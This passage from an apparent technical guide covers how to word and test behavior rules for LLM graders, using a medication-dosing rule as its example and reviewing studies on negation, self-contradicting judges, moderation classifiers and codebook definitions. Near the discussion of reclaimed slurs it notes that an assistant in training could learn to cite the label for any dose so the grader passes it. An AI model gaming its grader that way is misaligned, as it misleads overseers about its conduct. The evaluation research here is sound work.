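Separate grading matched GPT-4.1's verdicts slightly better for the two larger models, and joint grading matched them better for the two smaller ones. Training raised the agreement between Qwen3-8B's separate and joint verdicts from 81.9% to 87.4%, but moved its joint verdicts further from GPT-4.1's. GPT-4.1 can be wrong, so these figures don't show which method is more accurate.

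Scores for joint grading also depend heavily on what counts as a correct result. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), models received several policies at once, and a text counted as correct only if the model's labels were right under every policy in the prompt. The larger safeguard model scored 46.3% and the smaller one 43.6%, while the general-purpose gpt-5-thinking scored 43.2% and an internal OpenAI model did best with 52.2%. If errors were independent, a model that was right 86% of the time on each of five policies, or 93% on each of ten, would score about the same as the larger safeguard model. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies or a score for the same policies one at a time, so readers can't tell from the 46.3% score how much the policies interfered with one another.

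*AdaGuard* reports results for a trained 8-billion-parameter grader with policies of 51 to 100 rules. The grader correctly decided whether there was a violation in 88.4% of cases, but identified exactly the right set of broken rules in only 77.2%. In about 11% of cases, the verdict was right but the list of broken rules was wrong. This error matters when a precedence rule determines which of the listed violations count.

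Rules still need an order of precedence when they are graded separately. If the assistant refuses to give the parent the printed dose for an eight-year-old, a grader given only the direct-answer rule will report a violation, and combining the verdicts will fail the refusal. The developer can also ask the grader whether any direct answer would comply with the dosing rule, and have ordinary code ignore the direct-answer violation when the grader answers no. In the adult's case the grader answers yes, so the code still fails the refusal. None of these experiments tested this arrangement, but the four cases in the first table are enough to check that the code applies the intended order.

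## Wording conditions positively instead of by negation

In the dosing rule, "must not" forbids dosing advice, "unless" permits some of it, and "does not apply" forbids part of what "unless" permitted. A writer who has heard that language models handle negation badly may want to remove all three phrases.

The evidence for that belief comes from different tasks. A model writing text may have to leave something out, as in "do not use the word Paris". A model answering a question may have to notice a "not", as in "What is not the capital of Spain?" A grader has to decide whether someone else's answer meets a condition containing words such as "not", "unless" and "except". Only the grader's task matters directly to a policy writer, and failures on the other two are at most hints about how well models grade.

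### Words a model is told to avoid

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, 2,500 prompts that each had an obvious one-word answer. Every prompt told the model not to use that word. Rana first measured how likely the model was to give the word without the ban (P₀), then sampled 16 answers to each prompt with the ban in place. The model used the forbidden word in 5% of samples when P₀ was below 0.2 and in 44% when it was 0.8 or higher. The fitted curve, with σ as the logistic function, is:

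probability of a violation = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 × P₀)

In most of the failures Rana found, banning a word lowered its probability too little. At high values of P₀, the ban lowered the word's probability by an average of 0.90 in successes but only 0.19 in failures. Rana also found some support for the popular explanation that naming a word makes the model more likely to use it, since the ban raised the word's probability in 27% of failures, compared with 13% of successes.

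A grader reading "must not give dosing advice" compares that rule with an answer and writes a verdict. The rule doesn't require the grader to avoid producing anything, so this experiment gives no reason to remove "must not" from a policy prompt. The experiment is more relevant to the instructions for the grader's own output. A developer who wants no "unsure" verdicts should probably list the two allowed labels instead of writing "do not answer 'unsure'".

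### Questions that contain "not"

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, inserted "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" into questions from six benchmarks on facts, logical reasoning and images. This produced 105,048 examples, and they kept about half for the final test. For each model, they counted only the questions it had originally answered correctly, and checked whether its answer changed when the question was negated.

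Of the eight models, Gemma 3 27B repeated the original answer least often, in 37.4% of cases, and Llama 3.1 8B most often, in 71.1%. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated it in 39.7% of cases and GPT-5.6 Luna in 52.0%, so the problem isn't confined to small or old models.

Yoon and colleagues then examined the internals of four open models. When "not" appears in the question about Spain, some components retrieve "Madrid" less strongly, others keep the answer within the category of cities, and others promote a default answer such as "Paris". This default tends to be the same whatever the original answer was, so the model doesn't work out what to exclude and then choose from the rest. It repeats the original answer when that answer is also its default, or when it suppresses the answer too weakly. Repetition was more common when the model was more confident in the original answer.

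A team can't use these percentages to estimate grading errors, because a grader that rejects "violation" has only "permitted" left and doesn't have to find a replacement among many candidates. Weak suppression could still matter, in which case a grader should miss exceptions most often when the forbidden act is most obvious, for example when an answer states a dose in milligrams. Yoon and colleagues didn't test this, but a team could check it by sorting its missed exceptions by how plainly each answer gives a dose.

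### Asking graders the same question both ways

*When Wording Steers the Evaluation* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of graders. It gives 14 judge models opposite questions about the same text, such as "Is the following text toxic?" and "Is the following text non-toxic?" A judge that gives the same answer to both contradicts itself. The table shows the share of contradictory pairs for some of the judges.

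| Judge | Truthfulness | Jailbreak detection | Toxicity | Grammar | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 6.1% | 6.7% | 3.2% | 6.8% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5 | 5.6% | 10.7% | 2.1% | 4.7% | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5% | 5.5% | 3.2% | 7.4% | 7.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 22.3% | 32.7% | 5.7% | 6.1% | 16.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 59.4% | 80.1% | 34.2% | 91.6% | 66.3% |

Random variation explains little of this. When GPT-5-mini received identical prompts three times, its verdicts disagreed at a rate of only 0.8%.

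Jailbreak detection is the closest of these tasks to grading AI behavior. The judge decides whether a response "provided" concrete guidance toward a prohibited goal, or, in the negated version, whether it "avoided" such guidance. GPT-5 answered "yes" to both questions about a response describing a video game that glorifies violence against civilians. It cited the response's specific design elements to justify "provided" and the lack of concrete steps to justify "avoided".

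One verdict in each contradictory pair must be wrong, so GPT-5's 10.7% contradiction rate on jailbreaks implies an error rate of at least 5.3%, averaged over the two wordings. But Hwang and colleagues don't report which wording produced more correct verdicts, so their results show that polarity matters, but not that positive wording is more accurate.

The negative questions also used different kinds of negation ("not truthful", "avoid", "non-toxic" and "incorrect"), which may not be interchangeable. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) separates "not correct" from "incorrect" in its design, because a question such as "Is it not correct that...?" can sound like an invitation to agree.

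A grader's lean toward "yes" or "no" causes different errors under the two wordings. A grader that leans toward "no" will excuse too many violations when asked "Does this answer violate the rule?" and fail too many permitted answers when asked "Does this answer comply with the rule?" In Hwang and colleagues' tests, the OpenAI models leaned toward "no" by at most 1.4 percentage points, and the Llama models leaned toward "yes".

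### Reversing the criterion

A behavior rule is more like a scoring criterion than a short question. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) tested reversed criteria from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with clinician-written criteria. Mistral-7B wrote the reversed versions, and Qwen2.5-7B judged the same answer under both the original and the reversed criterion. The verdict should have flipped every time, but it flipped in only 16.8% of pairs when Gemma had written the answers and 32.2% when Llama had. In nearly all the other pairs, the judge marked both versions as unmet.

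This evidence against negation is weaker than it looks, because the same judge also did badly without it. When Bagaria and colleagues kept the criterion and replaced a satisfying answer with a violating one, the verdict changed correctly in only 37.7% of pairs. Some reversed criteria may also have been opposites rather than strict negations. For example, an answer that recommends no dose fails both "recommends a higher dose" and "recommends a lower dose". Bagaria's team checked the pairs by hand, but Qwen2.5-7B contradicted itself far less often on Hwang and colleagues' simpler questions, so the test material probably explains part of the result.

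Bagaria and colleagues also found that "not" and "fail" were more common in criteria that the judge marked as unmet. This correlation doesn't necessarily mean that the wording misled the judge, because criteria with those words often describe faults, which a good answer should not have.

Negatively worded criteria can confuse a grader about what "met" means. The grading prompt in *RubricHub* (2026) uses the criterion "fails to give the user accurate information" as an example and explains that an accurate answer does *not* meet it. The prompt in *LexRubric* (2026), a legal benchmark, explains the same point over several paragraphs. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) instead tells the model that writes new criteria to give them "positive polarity", so that a higher score always means a better response. These prompts show that developers expect the confusion, but they don't show how often it happens.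 Labels such as "violation" and "permitted" avoid it because they name the verdict directly.

Asking judges to look for faults can even improve their accuracy. Song, Zheng and Luo (2025), in *GRP*, had judges compare two answers and name either the better or the worse one. A judgment counted as correct only if it was right in both orders of presentation. On 350 pairs with known correct verdicts, asking for the worse answer raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.7% to 66.2%, Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 57.1% to 59.4% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 60.0% to 66.0%. The largest gains were in mathematics and reasoning, where one clear error can settle the comparison.

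Song and colleagues tested models from 2024, and the word "worse" contains no "not". But a grader looking for a violation, like one looking for the worse answer, is looking for a fault. Their result is therefore a reason to keep asking "Does this answer break the rule?" until a test shows that the compliance question works better.

### Why a reversed question can miss a bias

Matching verdicts on both questions aren't enough to show that a developer can trust a grader, as Huang (2026) shows in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*. He asked ten frontier models whether they approved or opposed a course of action in 20 moral dilemmas. He also varied which option came first and replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B. This let him measure separately, on a scale from −1 to 1, how much the models favored a particular word, its position and the affirmative verdict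 itself.

With reasoning off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a bias of −0.91 in the simple check. The word "no" accounted for −0.70 and the option printed last for −0.21. GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning scored only −0.08 and would have passed, but with neutral labels it favored the affirmative verdict by 0.42, the largest such bias in the study. An aversion to the word "yes" could have hidden this preference in the simple check.

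Huang models the effect of wording as:

p = σ((θ ± m) / s)

Here p is the probability of endorsing a course of action, θ is the model's underlying view, and m is the effect of the wording, which is added to θ under one wording and subtracted under the other. s sets how gradually p changes. If m is 0.2 and s is 0.1, a model with no preference (θ = 0) endorses the action 88% of the time under one wording and 12% under the other. With a strong preference (θ = 0.8), it endorses the action more than 99% of the time under both. If graders behave similarly, polarity will matter most in boundary cases, and testing only easy examples will not reveal its effect.

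Huang also had models state their decisions in free text, which a second model then converted into labels. Two families of judges agreed on 99.3% of the decisions that both had labeled. A grader could also write "the answer repeats the printed dose for an adult" before a separate step assigns the verdict. But dilemmas have no agreed answers, so the agreement doesn't show that this would make verdicts on a rule more accurate.

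None of these experiments compared "unless" with "only if" or tested double negatives inside a policy, so a writer has to reason through those choices and test them.

### An affirmative version of the dosing rule

The exception and its override can become one affirmative sentence:

> The assistant must not give medication dosing advice, except to repeat the printed label dose for a person aged 12 or over.

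As before, P means that the answer gives dosing advice, E that it only repeats the label, and X that the medicine is for a child under 12. Let A mean that it is for a person aged 12 or over. The new rule is:

violation = P and not (E and A)

"Not (E and A)" means the same as "not E or not A", since it is true whenever E or A is false. If the patient is a person of known age, "not A" is the same as X. Substituting X gives the original formula, P and (not E or X), so the verdicts in all four rows of the original table don't change. The grader now checks whether two affirmative conditions, E and A, both hold, and no longer has to cancel an exception.

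The two versions differ when the age is unknown. Suppose a user asks only, "What dose does the box give?" The original exception applies because nothing shows that the medicine is for a child under 12, but a strict grader may report a violation under the new version because nothing shows that the person is 12 or over. The writer can restore the original result by adding, "If nothing indicates the person's age, assume that they are 12 or over." The new version also excludes a dose printed on a dog's medicine, which the original permits. "For anyone except a child under 12" would cover the dog, but it brings back the negation.

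Less careful rewrites change more. The original prohibition stays in place in the second row of this table, but the new sentence replaces the whole rule in the other rows.

| Careless wording | Answer | Original verdict | New verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Repeating only the printed label dose for a person aged 12 or over is allowed." | Suggests a higher dose to an adult | Violation | Undecided |
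| "Repeating the printed label dose for a person aged 12 or over is allowed." | Repeats an adult's dose, then suggests doubling it | Violation | Arguably permitted |
| "The assistant must repeat the printed label dose for a person aged 12 or over." | Refuses to tell an adult the dose | Permitted | Violation |
| "When discussing doses, the assistant should keep to the label." | Repeats the printed dose for an eight-year-old | Violation | Permitted |

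The last wording also replaces "must not" with "should", which can weaken a rule by itself. Weng and colleagues compared strict and lenient policies that covered the same risks but differed in phrases such as "must not" and "should avoid". Switching from the strict policy to the lenient one changed between 32% and 71% of the judges' verdicts, almost always toward "safe".

### Why the prohibition should stay

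A list of permitted cases leaves the status of other cases unclear. If the policy lists only repeating a label as allowed, one grader may infer that all other dosing advice is forbidden, while another may find no rule against it. "Dosing advice is allowed only if it repeats the label" forbids all other dosing advice, but strictly speaking it doesn't establish that every answer repeating the label is allowed. Keeping "must not give medication dosing advice" and stating the exception affirmatively makes clear both that repeating the label is allowed and that other dosing advice is forbidden.

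Another option is to split the rule into two prohibitions, one on advice beyond the label and one on advice for a child under 12. This version contains "must not" twice, but neither prohibition cancels any part of the other.

Comparing the original with the affirmative version wouldn't isolate the effect of negation, because the rewrite also merges the override into the exception. A third version can separate the two changes by keeping the original first sentence and replacing the second with "This exception applies only if the medicine is for a person aged 12 or over." If this version performs like the original and the merged version does better, the simpler structure is the more likely cause. All three versions need the same instruction for unknown ages.

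The test should include answers that seem to qualify but don't. In *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark where models apply policies given in the prompt, exception rules were the largest source of errors for most models once the policies included them. A common mistake was to react to one phrase that resembled the exception and overlook context showing that it didn't apply. An answer that begins "According to the label" and then recommends a higher dose could mislead a grader in this way under any of the three wordings.

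## Defining terms, and whether graders follow the definitions

Two people can agree on every sentence of the dosing rule and still reach opposite verdicts because they understand "only repeats" or "label" differently. Most vendors advise defining such terms in the policy prompt, which can settle the disagreement. But a definition helps only if the grader uses it instead of the meaning it already associates with the word.

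### Three terms in the dosing rule

The table defines three terms and gives a boundary case that each definition settles. The patient is an adult in every case.

| Term | Definition | Boundary case | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dosing advice | A statement about how much of a medicine to take, how often or for how long | The assistant tells the user to stop the tablets once the rash has gone, which the label doesn't mention | Violation, because the answer gives no amount but is about duration |
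| Only repeats | All the dosing advice in the answer is also on the label, with the same meaning | The assistant repeats the printed dose and adds that the tablets go down better with food | Permitted, because the remark about food isn't dosing advice |
| Label | Text that the manufacturer printed on the package | The assistant repeats the dose from a pharmacist's sticker on the box | Violation, because the sticker isn't part of the label |

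In the rule's formula, P and (not E or X), the definition of "dosing advice" determines P, and the definitions of "only repeats" and "label" determine E. Broadening "dosing advice" makes more answers violations, while broadening "only repeats" or "label" permits more answers. A writer can therefore widen the exception without editing the sentence that contains it. For instance, if "label" included the sticker, the assistant could repeat a dose that a doctor had chosen for someone else in the household.

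The sticker is also a good test of whether the grader uses the definition. Many people would call it a label, so ordinary usage and the definition lead to opposite verdicts. In most cases the two agree, so a grader can score well on them without using the definition.

### Early tests with political codebooks

Social scientists face the same problem when they use language models to sort texts into categories. They define the categories in a codebook, often in ways that differ from ordinary usage. For example, one codebook counts rallies in support of a person as protests, while another excludes them. In *Codebook LLMs*, Halterman and Keith (2024) examined whether models with 7 to 12 billion parameters follow such definitions, using codebooks on protests in the United States, political violence in Pakistan and party manifestos.

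Researchers designed seven behavioral tests and ran them on four models using the Pakistan codebook, which has 12 categories. Three of the tests check basic recall, such as whether a model can name a category when given its exact definition. Three of the four models did well on these. Another test reverses or shuffles the order of the categories, which shouldn't affect the results, but all four models changed some of their labels.

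Halterman and Keith gave the last three tests to Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B:

- Exclusion criteria: They added a note to the codebook that a category "does not apply if the document discusses an elephant", and a sentence supporting elephants to the document. The model should reject the category only when both additions are present. To pass, it has to answer correctly with both, with neither and with each one alone.
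- Generic labels: They replaced informative names such as "riot" with names such as "LABEL_1".
- Swapped labels: They kept the names but paired each with another category's definition.

Both models did poorly on the exclusion test and were less accurate when the labels were generic or swapped. They evidently relied on what the labels normally mean.

The elephant note works like an exception, and it is useful because it is so arbitrary that no model could have learned it in training. A model can miss the exception by ignoring the note, or wrongly grant it by rejecting the category whenever the note is present, even if the document has no elephant in it. A team could add a similar clause to its own rule to check whether its grader reads exceptions at all.

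Mistral also failed to apply a real exclusion. It labeled a passage on financial support for poor university students as welfare, with education as an alternative, although the welfare entry includes the sentence "This category excludes education."

Halterman and Keith restructured the codebooks so that each category had a short definition, followed where necessary by what it included and excluded. Mistral's F1 score rose from 0.51 to 0.65 on the protest reports and from 0.44 to 0.53 on the Pakistan reports, but hardly changed on the manifestos. The restructuring altered several things at once, so the definitions may not have caused the improvement. When the researchers removed parts of the Pakistan codebook step by step, Mistral did better in one comparison with only the label names than with both names and definitions.

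### Definitions against names and examples

A grader's interpretation of a category can come from the category's definition, its name or labeled examples in the prompt. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, separated these influences by making them conflict. Using the same three datasets, they moved every definition, unchanged, to a different label. If the definition of a march is now under the label "rally", a model that follows the definitions should label a march "rally".

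The table shows how often Mistral 7B did so. The figures are averages over ten rearrangements, each with 1,000 documents per dataset.

| Dataset | Followed the moved definition | Kept the original label | Chose another label | Gave an invalid answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US protests | 10.8% | 55.8% | 32.4% | 1.1% |
| Violence in Pakistan | 12.9% | 20.9% | 65.3% | 0.9% |
| Party manifestos | 3.2% | 30.3% | 57.9% | 8.6% |

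Mistral kept the original label more often than it followed the definition on all three datasets. On two of them, however, it most often chose a label that fitted neither, which suggests confusion as much as reliance on the names. Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model, did better on a smaller sample, but it still followed the definitions in only 24.5% of cases on the protest and Pakistan reports and in none on the manifestos.

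Mishra and colleagues gave two models ordinary training on texts that people had labeled under the original codebooks. Accuracy with those codebooks improved on every dataset, but the models became even more likely to keep the original labels when the definitions moved, by 4.6 to 29.4 percentage points. Only one of the six combinations of model and dataset showed a reliable increase in following the definitions, of just 2 points.

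These percentages probably overstate the problem for behavior rules. Policy writers rarely give a word another word's definition. They are more likely to narrow its meaning slightly. This experiment left the content of every definition unchanged, so it didn't test whether models notice a change in what a word covers. The models were also all open-weight and well below the current frontier.

For each text to be labeled, Mishra and colleagues added the most similar texts from the training data to the prompt, along with their labels. On the Pakistan reports, this raised Mistral's F1 score from 0.548 to 0.774. But a simple program that chose the most common label among the same examples achieved 93% of that gain without using a language model. The examples helped mainly by showing how people had labeled similar cases, not by helping the model understand the definitions.

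When the examples contradicted the definitions, the examples had more influence. Mistral's score on the Pakistan reports fell from 0.774 to 0.455 when the researchers kept the correct definitions but altered the labels on the examples. They also moved every definition while keeping the old labels on the examples, and Mistral scored about 0.02 against the moved definitions. After they relabeled the examples to match, it scored between 0.49 and 0.70, depending on the dataset.

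When someone revises a definition, examples written for the old one can mislead the grader. Suppose a team decides that "label" no longer includes the pharmacist's sticker, but the prompt still contains an example where the assistant repeats a dose from the sticker and the verdict is "permitted". The grader may keep excusing such answers, and the team could wrongly conclude that the new definition is unclear.

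### An exception that depends on who is speaking

Some exceptions depend on facts that the text doesn't contain. People sometimes use a slur for their own community to express pride or friendship, and a moderation policy may exempt this "reclaimed" use. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested whether automated systems can tell it from derogatory use. They used 300 social media posts, each containing one of three slurs and labeled by at least five members of the community concerned.

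The study tested four general-purpose models (GPT-4o, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and WildChat), four moderation systems (OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, LlamaGuard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard) and Perspective API, an older moderation service. None agreed well with the annotators. Across all three slurs, Cohen's kappa ranged from −0.10 (below chance) to 0.30. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post as harmful.

Chance and Chang then compared a basic prompt with one that defined "reclaimed" and "derogatory". The longer prompt brought the verdicts of GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation and Gemma 2 closer to the annotators' labels, but it made Llama 3 and WildChat less accurate. It also made words from the definitions, such as "camaraderie" and "low opinion", prominent in the models' explanations. "Reclamatory", which appeared only in the longer prompt, even became the most distinctive word in explanations of why a use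 of the n-word was *derogatory*.

Chance and Chang conclude from this that definitions change how models justify a decision more than the decision itself. That comparison is hard to establish because changes in vocabulary and changes in verdicts have no common scale. But the result shows that a grader can repeat a definition in its explanation and still reach the wrong verdict. A team that reads explanations to check its grader shouldn't treat a quoted definition as proof that the grader applied it.

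Unlike the basic prompt, the longer one also told the model that it was an expert in sociolinguistics and that it should assume the author belonged to the community. The annotators had made the same assumption about the author, so some of the improvement may have come from giving the model that assumption rather than from the definitions.

Chance and Chang's test of ShieldGemma is the closest to adding an exception to a behavior rule. ShieldGemma estimates the probability that a text violates a written policy. Chance and Chang added a statement to its hate-speech policy that reclaimed language is not a violation. The estimated probability fell by an average of 0.13 for posts with reclaimed language, but also by 0.06 for derogatory posts. The exception made ShieldGemma more lenient in general, much as the enhanced prompt did to Opus 4.6 in the spacecraft test.

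ShieldGemma's F1 score still rose from 0.45 to 0.64, the largest gain in the study. This score measures success at finding reclaimed posts, which made up about 59% of the sample, so a more lenient system tends to score higher. A system that called every post reclaimed would score about 0.74 (2 × 0.59 / 1.59). ShieldGemma may have become slightly better at telling the two uses apart, since the fall was larger for reclaimed posts, but Chance and Chang found no evidence of this.

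The main difficulty was missing information, which a better definition could not have supplied. The longer prompt's definition describes reclaimed use as happening "among members of the community", but a grader can seldom tell from a short post whether its author is a member. The dosing rule has a similar gap. If the assistant writes, "The label gives 400 mg every six hours," the grader can't check this without seeing the package. The grader has to trust the assistant however precisely the prompt defines "label" and "only repeats", so an assistant in training could learn to attribute any dose to the label.

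### Replacing the clause to see whether the verdict changes

Another way to check whether a grader uses the rule is to keep the answer the same and change the rule. *TenetBench* (Anichkov, Vinogradov et al., 2026) did this with Russian codes of professional ethics. The benchmark contains requests that would lead an assistant to breach a specific clause. In one, a notary asks for improper wording in a deed. A judge model receives the clause, the situation, the request and the assistant's answer, and decides whether the answer conflicts with the clause.

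The researchers took 300 answers that the judge had marked as violations. The verdict changed to "not violated" in 91.3% of cases when they replaced the original clause with one from another profession's code, and in 68.7% when they used a different clause from the same code. Random variation can't explain this, because the judge gave identical verdicts in all three runs with the original clauses.

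Two clauses of one code can forbid the same answer, so the lower figure for the same code doesn't mean that the judge was less attentive. In a hand check of 30 substitutions within the same code, the replacement clause applied in 9. The judge still reported a violation in 6 of the 30 cases, including 5 of the 9 where the clause applied. In a check of 30 substitutions from other professions, none of the replacement clauses applied, so most of the violations the judge still reported there were probably errors.

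This result is more encouraging for policy writers than the experiments with moved definitions, but the task was easier. The replacement clauses often concerned a different subject, and "violated" kept its ordinary meaning, so the judge never had to apply a definition that conflicted with a label's name. Anichkov and colleagues also started only from violations, so a judge that answered "not violated" whenever a clause looked out of place would pass their test.

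The researchers point out that following a clause isn't the same as following it correctly, and they measured correctness separately by comparing the judge with human specialists. On whether an answer conflicted with its clause, the judge and the specialists agreed at 0.915 on Gwet's AC1, a chance-corrected measure with a maximum of 1. However, the judge was helped by two fields in its prompt that were left over from the construction of the task. When the researchers removed them, 13% of the violation verdicts under the original clauses disappeared.

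A more precise test would change only what the definition covers. The team would grade the answer about the pharmacist's sticker twice, first with a definition of "label" that includes stickers and then with one that excludes them. The verdict should change from "permitted" to "violation". An answer that repeats the manufacturer's text should be permitted both times. If it isn't, the grader may just be stricter when a definition contains an exclusion.

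### Training a grader on contradictory policies

Zentropi trained its CoPE model on contrasts of this kind. *CoPE* calls the method contradictory example training. Each training item consists of a policy, a text and a label, and the same text has different labels under different policies. The model can't succeed by learning which texts usually look harmful, because the correct label depends on the policy.

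The developers wrote a moderate policy for each of seven areas, including hate speech, self-harm and drug sales. Each policy had a definition, lists of violations and exceptions, and some borderline examples. They then wrote four stricter or more permissive versions, partly by adding or removing exceptions. In some areas they also made three to five small changes to each version, such as taking one group off the list of protected groups.

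To produce the labels, the developers had Claude 3 Opus reword each policy without changing its meaning. A moderation tool based on GPT-4 labeled the texts under both wordings, and people reviewed the texts whose labels differed. The developers then clarified the policy and repeated the process until the two sets of labels matched with an F1 score above 0.9. This greatly reduced manual work, but if the tool misapplied an exception the same way under both wordings, no one would have reviewed the error.

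The developers tested CoPE, which has 9 billion parameters, on texts and policy versions kept out of training, and on Ethos, a public hate-speech dataset with its own labeling guidelines. The table gives F1 scores.

| Test | CoPE | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 91% | 87% | 73% |
| Hate speech (Ethos) | 84% | 84% | 74% |
| Toxic speech | 90% | 75% | 49% |
| Sexual content | 89% | 82% | 64% |
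| Self-harm | 88% | 88% | 70% |
| Harassment | 73% | 30% | 50% |

CoPE matched or beat GPT-4o on all six tests, although GPT-4o is now an old model. The comparison doesn't include Gemma 2 9B, the model the developers started from, so we can't tell how much the training contributed. The labels for most of the tests also came from the developers' own process.

"Unseen policies" here mostly means new versions of policies in areas that CoPE had trained on. A rule about medication doses would be further from its training. The developers also excluded policies that require judging intent or whether a claim is true, and deciding whether an answer faithfully repeats a label can require such a judgment. *CoPE* does not score exceptions separately.

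Still, CoPE handled new policy versions better than Halterman and Keith's trained models handled new codebooks. Training on their codebooks raised Mistral's F1 score on the Pakistan reports from 0.53 to 0.82, but the trained models did poorly on codebooks they hadn't seen. Each training text had only one correct label, so a model could learn the labels without using the definitions. The contradictory labels in CoPE's training are a plausible reason for its better result, though the two projects also differed in their models, their data and how unfamiliar the test policies were.

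A developer could apply the method to behavior rules. One version of the dosing rule might set the age limit at 12 and another at 16, so that an answer repeating the printed dose for a 14-year-old violates only one of them. Some versions could also omit the exception.

### When a definition is not enough

To decide how to fix a failed verdict, the team can give two careful readers the case and exactly what the grader saw. If they disagree because a word is unclear, as with "only repeats" and the remark about food, the term needs a definition, which should name the disputed kind of case. A general paraphrase would probably not settle the disagreement.

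If both readers apply the definition easily and the grader doesn't, the word's usual meaning may be the obstacle. The writer can choose a term that already means what the definition specifies, such as "manufacturer's packaging text" instead of "label". None of these studies tested such a change, but it should reduce the conflict that Mistral handled badly. A pair of examples can also help, one with the manufacturer's text and one with the sticker, as long as every other example in the prompt agrees with them. The team then has to test the grader on different cases, since it could get these two right by copying the answers from the prompt.

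If the readers can't reach a verdict because a fact is missing, the grader needs more context. For the dosing rule, that context is the text of the label and anything the user has said about the patient's age. If the developer can't supply the fact, the prompt needs to state a default assumption or allow a "missing information" verdict.

Sometimes a grader gives the same verdict after the team reverses the definition, even though the readers agree, the facts are complete and the examples are consistent. More rewording is then unlikely to help, and the team should try another grader or train one on contrasting versions of the rule.

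## Revising a rule and testing it again

A team that traces a wrong verdict to a rule's wording still has to test whether new wording works. Tai and Li (2026) developed an audit for this in *When F1 Is Not Enough* and applied it to two political science codebooks. They changed the text of each codebook but kept the grader, its prompt and its settings the same.

One codebook, the Pakistan codebook that Halterman and Keith also used, has 12 types of political violence. The other sorts national leaders' statements about European Council summits into four categories: claiming credit, sharing credit, shifting blame and merely describing.

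### The five steps of the audit

Tai and Li divided the labeled documents for each codebook into two samples. They used the development sample to find problems and write revisions, and the held-out sample only to test the results. The Pakistan samples had 573 and 1,045 documents, and the summit samples had 172 and 321. Llama 3.3 70B was the grader. The audit has five steps:

1. Screen the categories. Find the category with clearly the lowest F1 score and the one with the largest gap between precision and recall.
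2. Locate the errors. Compare the grader's labels with the reference labels to see which categories it confuses.
3. Attribute the errors. For each common confusion, a person reads five to ten of the affected documents alongside the codebook.
4. Revise the faulty entries one at a time.
5. Test the original and each revision on the held-out sample.

The first two steps need little data. Tai and Li repeated them on 200 random subsets with 20 documents per category, and the same category of the Pakistan codebook was the weakest in 96% of the subsets.

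In the third step, the reader assigns each error to one of four sources. The table applies them to the dosing rule.

| Source | How the reader recognizes it | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model error | The text clearly supports the reference label | The grader permits the printed dose for an eight-year-old | Leave the text alone |
| Reference label | The text supports the grader, or similar cases have different labels | An annotator marked that answer "permitted" | Re-examine the label |
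| Codebook defect | The text is incomplete, ambiguous or contradictory, but its intent is clear | An example in the prompt marks an adult's label dose as a violation | Clarify the text |
| Substantive issue | The text doesn't settle the question | Nobody has decided whether a pharmacist's sticker is a label | Ask whoever owns the rule |

Tai and Li revise an entry only for a codebook defect, and only if the same problem recurs in most of the documents reviewed. This stops a team from rewording a rule until it reproduces bad labels. But not revising a rule in response to model errors may be too strict for behavior rules. A clear but deeply nested rule has no defect by this standard, yet a flatter version with the same meaning might be easier for a grader to apply.

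### A fallback category without conditions

The weakest category in the Pakistan codebook was "Other", with an F1 score of 0.404 on the development sample. Llama correctly labeled only 42% of the documents in this category and mislabeled 30% as assassinations. Tai and Li found a defect in the codebook entry for each of these two categories.

| Entry | Original wording | Revised wording |
|---|---|---|
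| Other | Incidents that are "not easily categorized" or don't fit another category | The report says too little about the perpetrator and target to choose another category, or the event falls outside all of them. "Other" is not a default when another category plausibly applies |
| Assassination | Applies "when a body is found with bullet wounds or other marks of violence" | Applies to such a body when the report shows that the victim was "deliberately singled out". Unexplained deaths with no sign of this are "Other" |

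They revised "Other" first and then added the change to "Assassination". The table gives F1 scores on the held-out sample.

| Category | Original | "Other" revised | Both revised | Total change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other | 0.429 | 0.487 | 0.535 | +0.106 (0.031 to 0.185) |
| Assassination | 0.746 | 0.753 | 0.779 | +0.033 (−0.027 to 0.088) |
| Riot | 0.725 | 0.773 | 0.771 | +0.046 (0.005 to 0.090) |
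| Average of all 12 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.734 | +0.003 (−0.011 to 0.017) |

The improvement in "Other" is clear only after both revisions, since the interval for the first revision alone includes zero (−0.008 to 0.129). The improvement hardly shows in the average over all 12 categories.

The gain for riots may come from the new text for "Other", which includes a note that a clash between groups is a riot even if it isn't political. Tai and Li describe the gain as a spillover because they never edited the entry for riots, but the note is a direct instruction about riots.

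Results got worse in one category, government attacks on civilians, where Llama's recall fell from 33% to 26%. Tai and Li had decided not to revise the entry for this category because near-identical reports of security forces destroying militants' hideouts had different reference labels. Some of the correct answers that were lost may therefore have been scored as correct only because they matched wrong labels.

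Llama seems to have used the new text, not just the category names. When Tai and Li replaced every name with a code, the F1 score for "Other" on the development sample still rose from 0.235 to 0.416. They also compared Llama with the Mistral model that Halterman and Keith had trained on this codebook. Mistral had the higher average score (0.787 against 0.753 for Llama with both revisions) but scored only 0.232 on "Other", against Llama's 0.569. The comparison favors Llama somewhat, because Tai and Li wrote the revisions after studying the same documents.

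The change to "Assassination" is the closest to revising a behavior rule. The original sentence was too broad, and the revision put the missing condition beside it. But each revision also added examples and other guidance, so the experiment can't show which part helped. Neither entry has an exception with an override.

### Two clauses that conflicted

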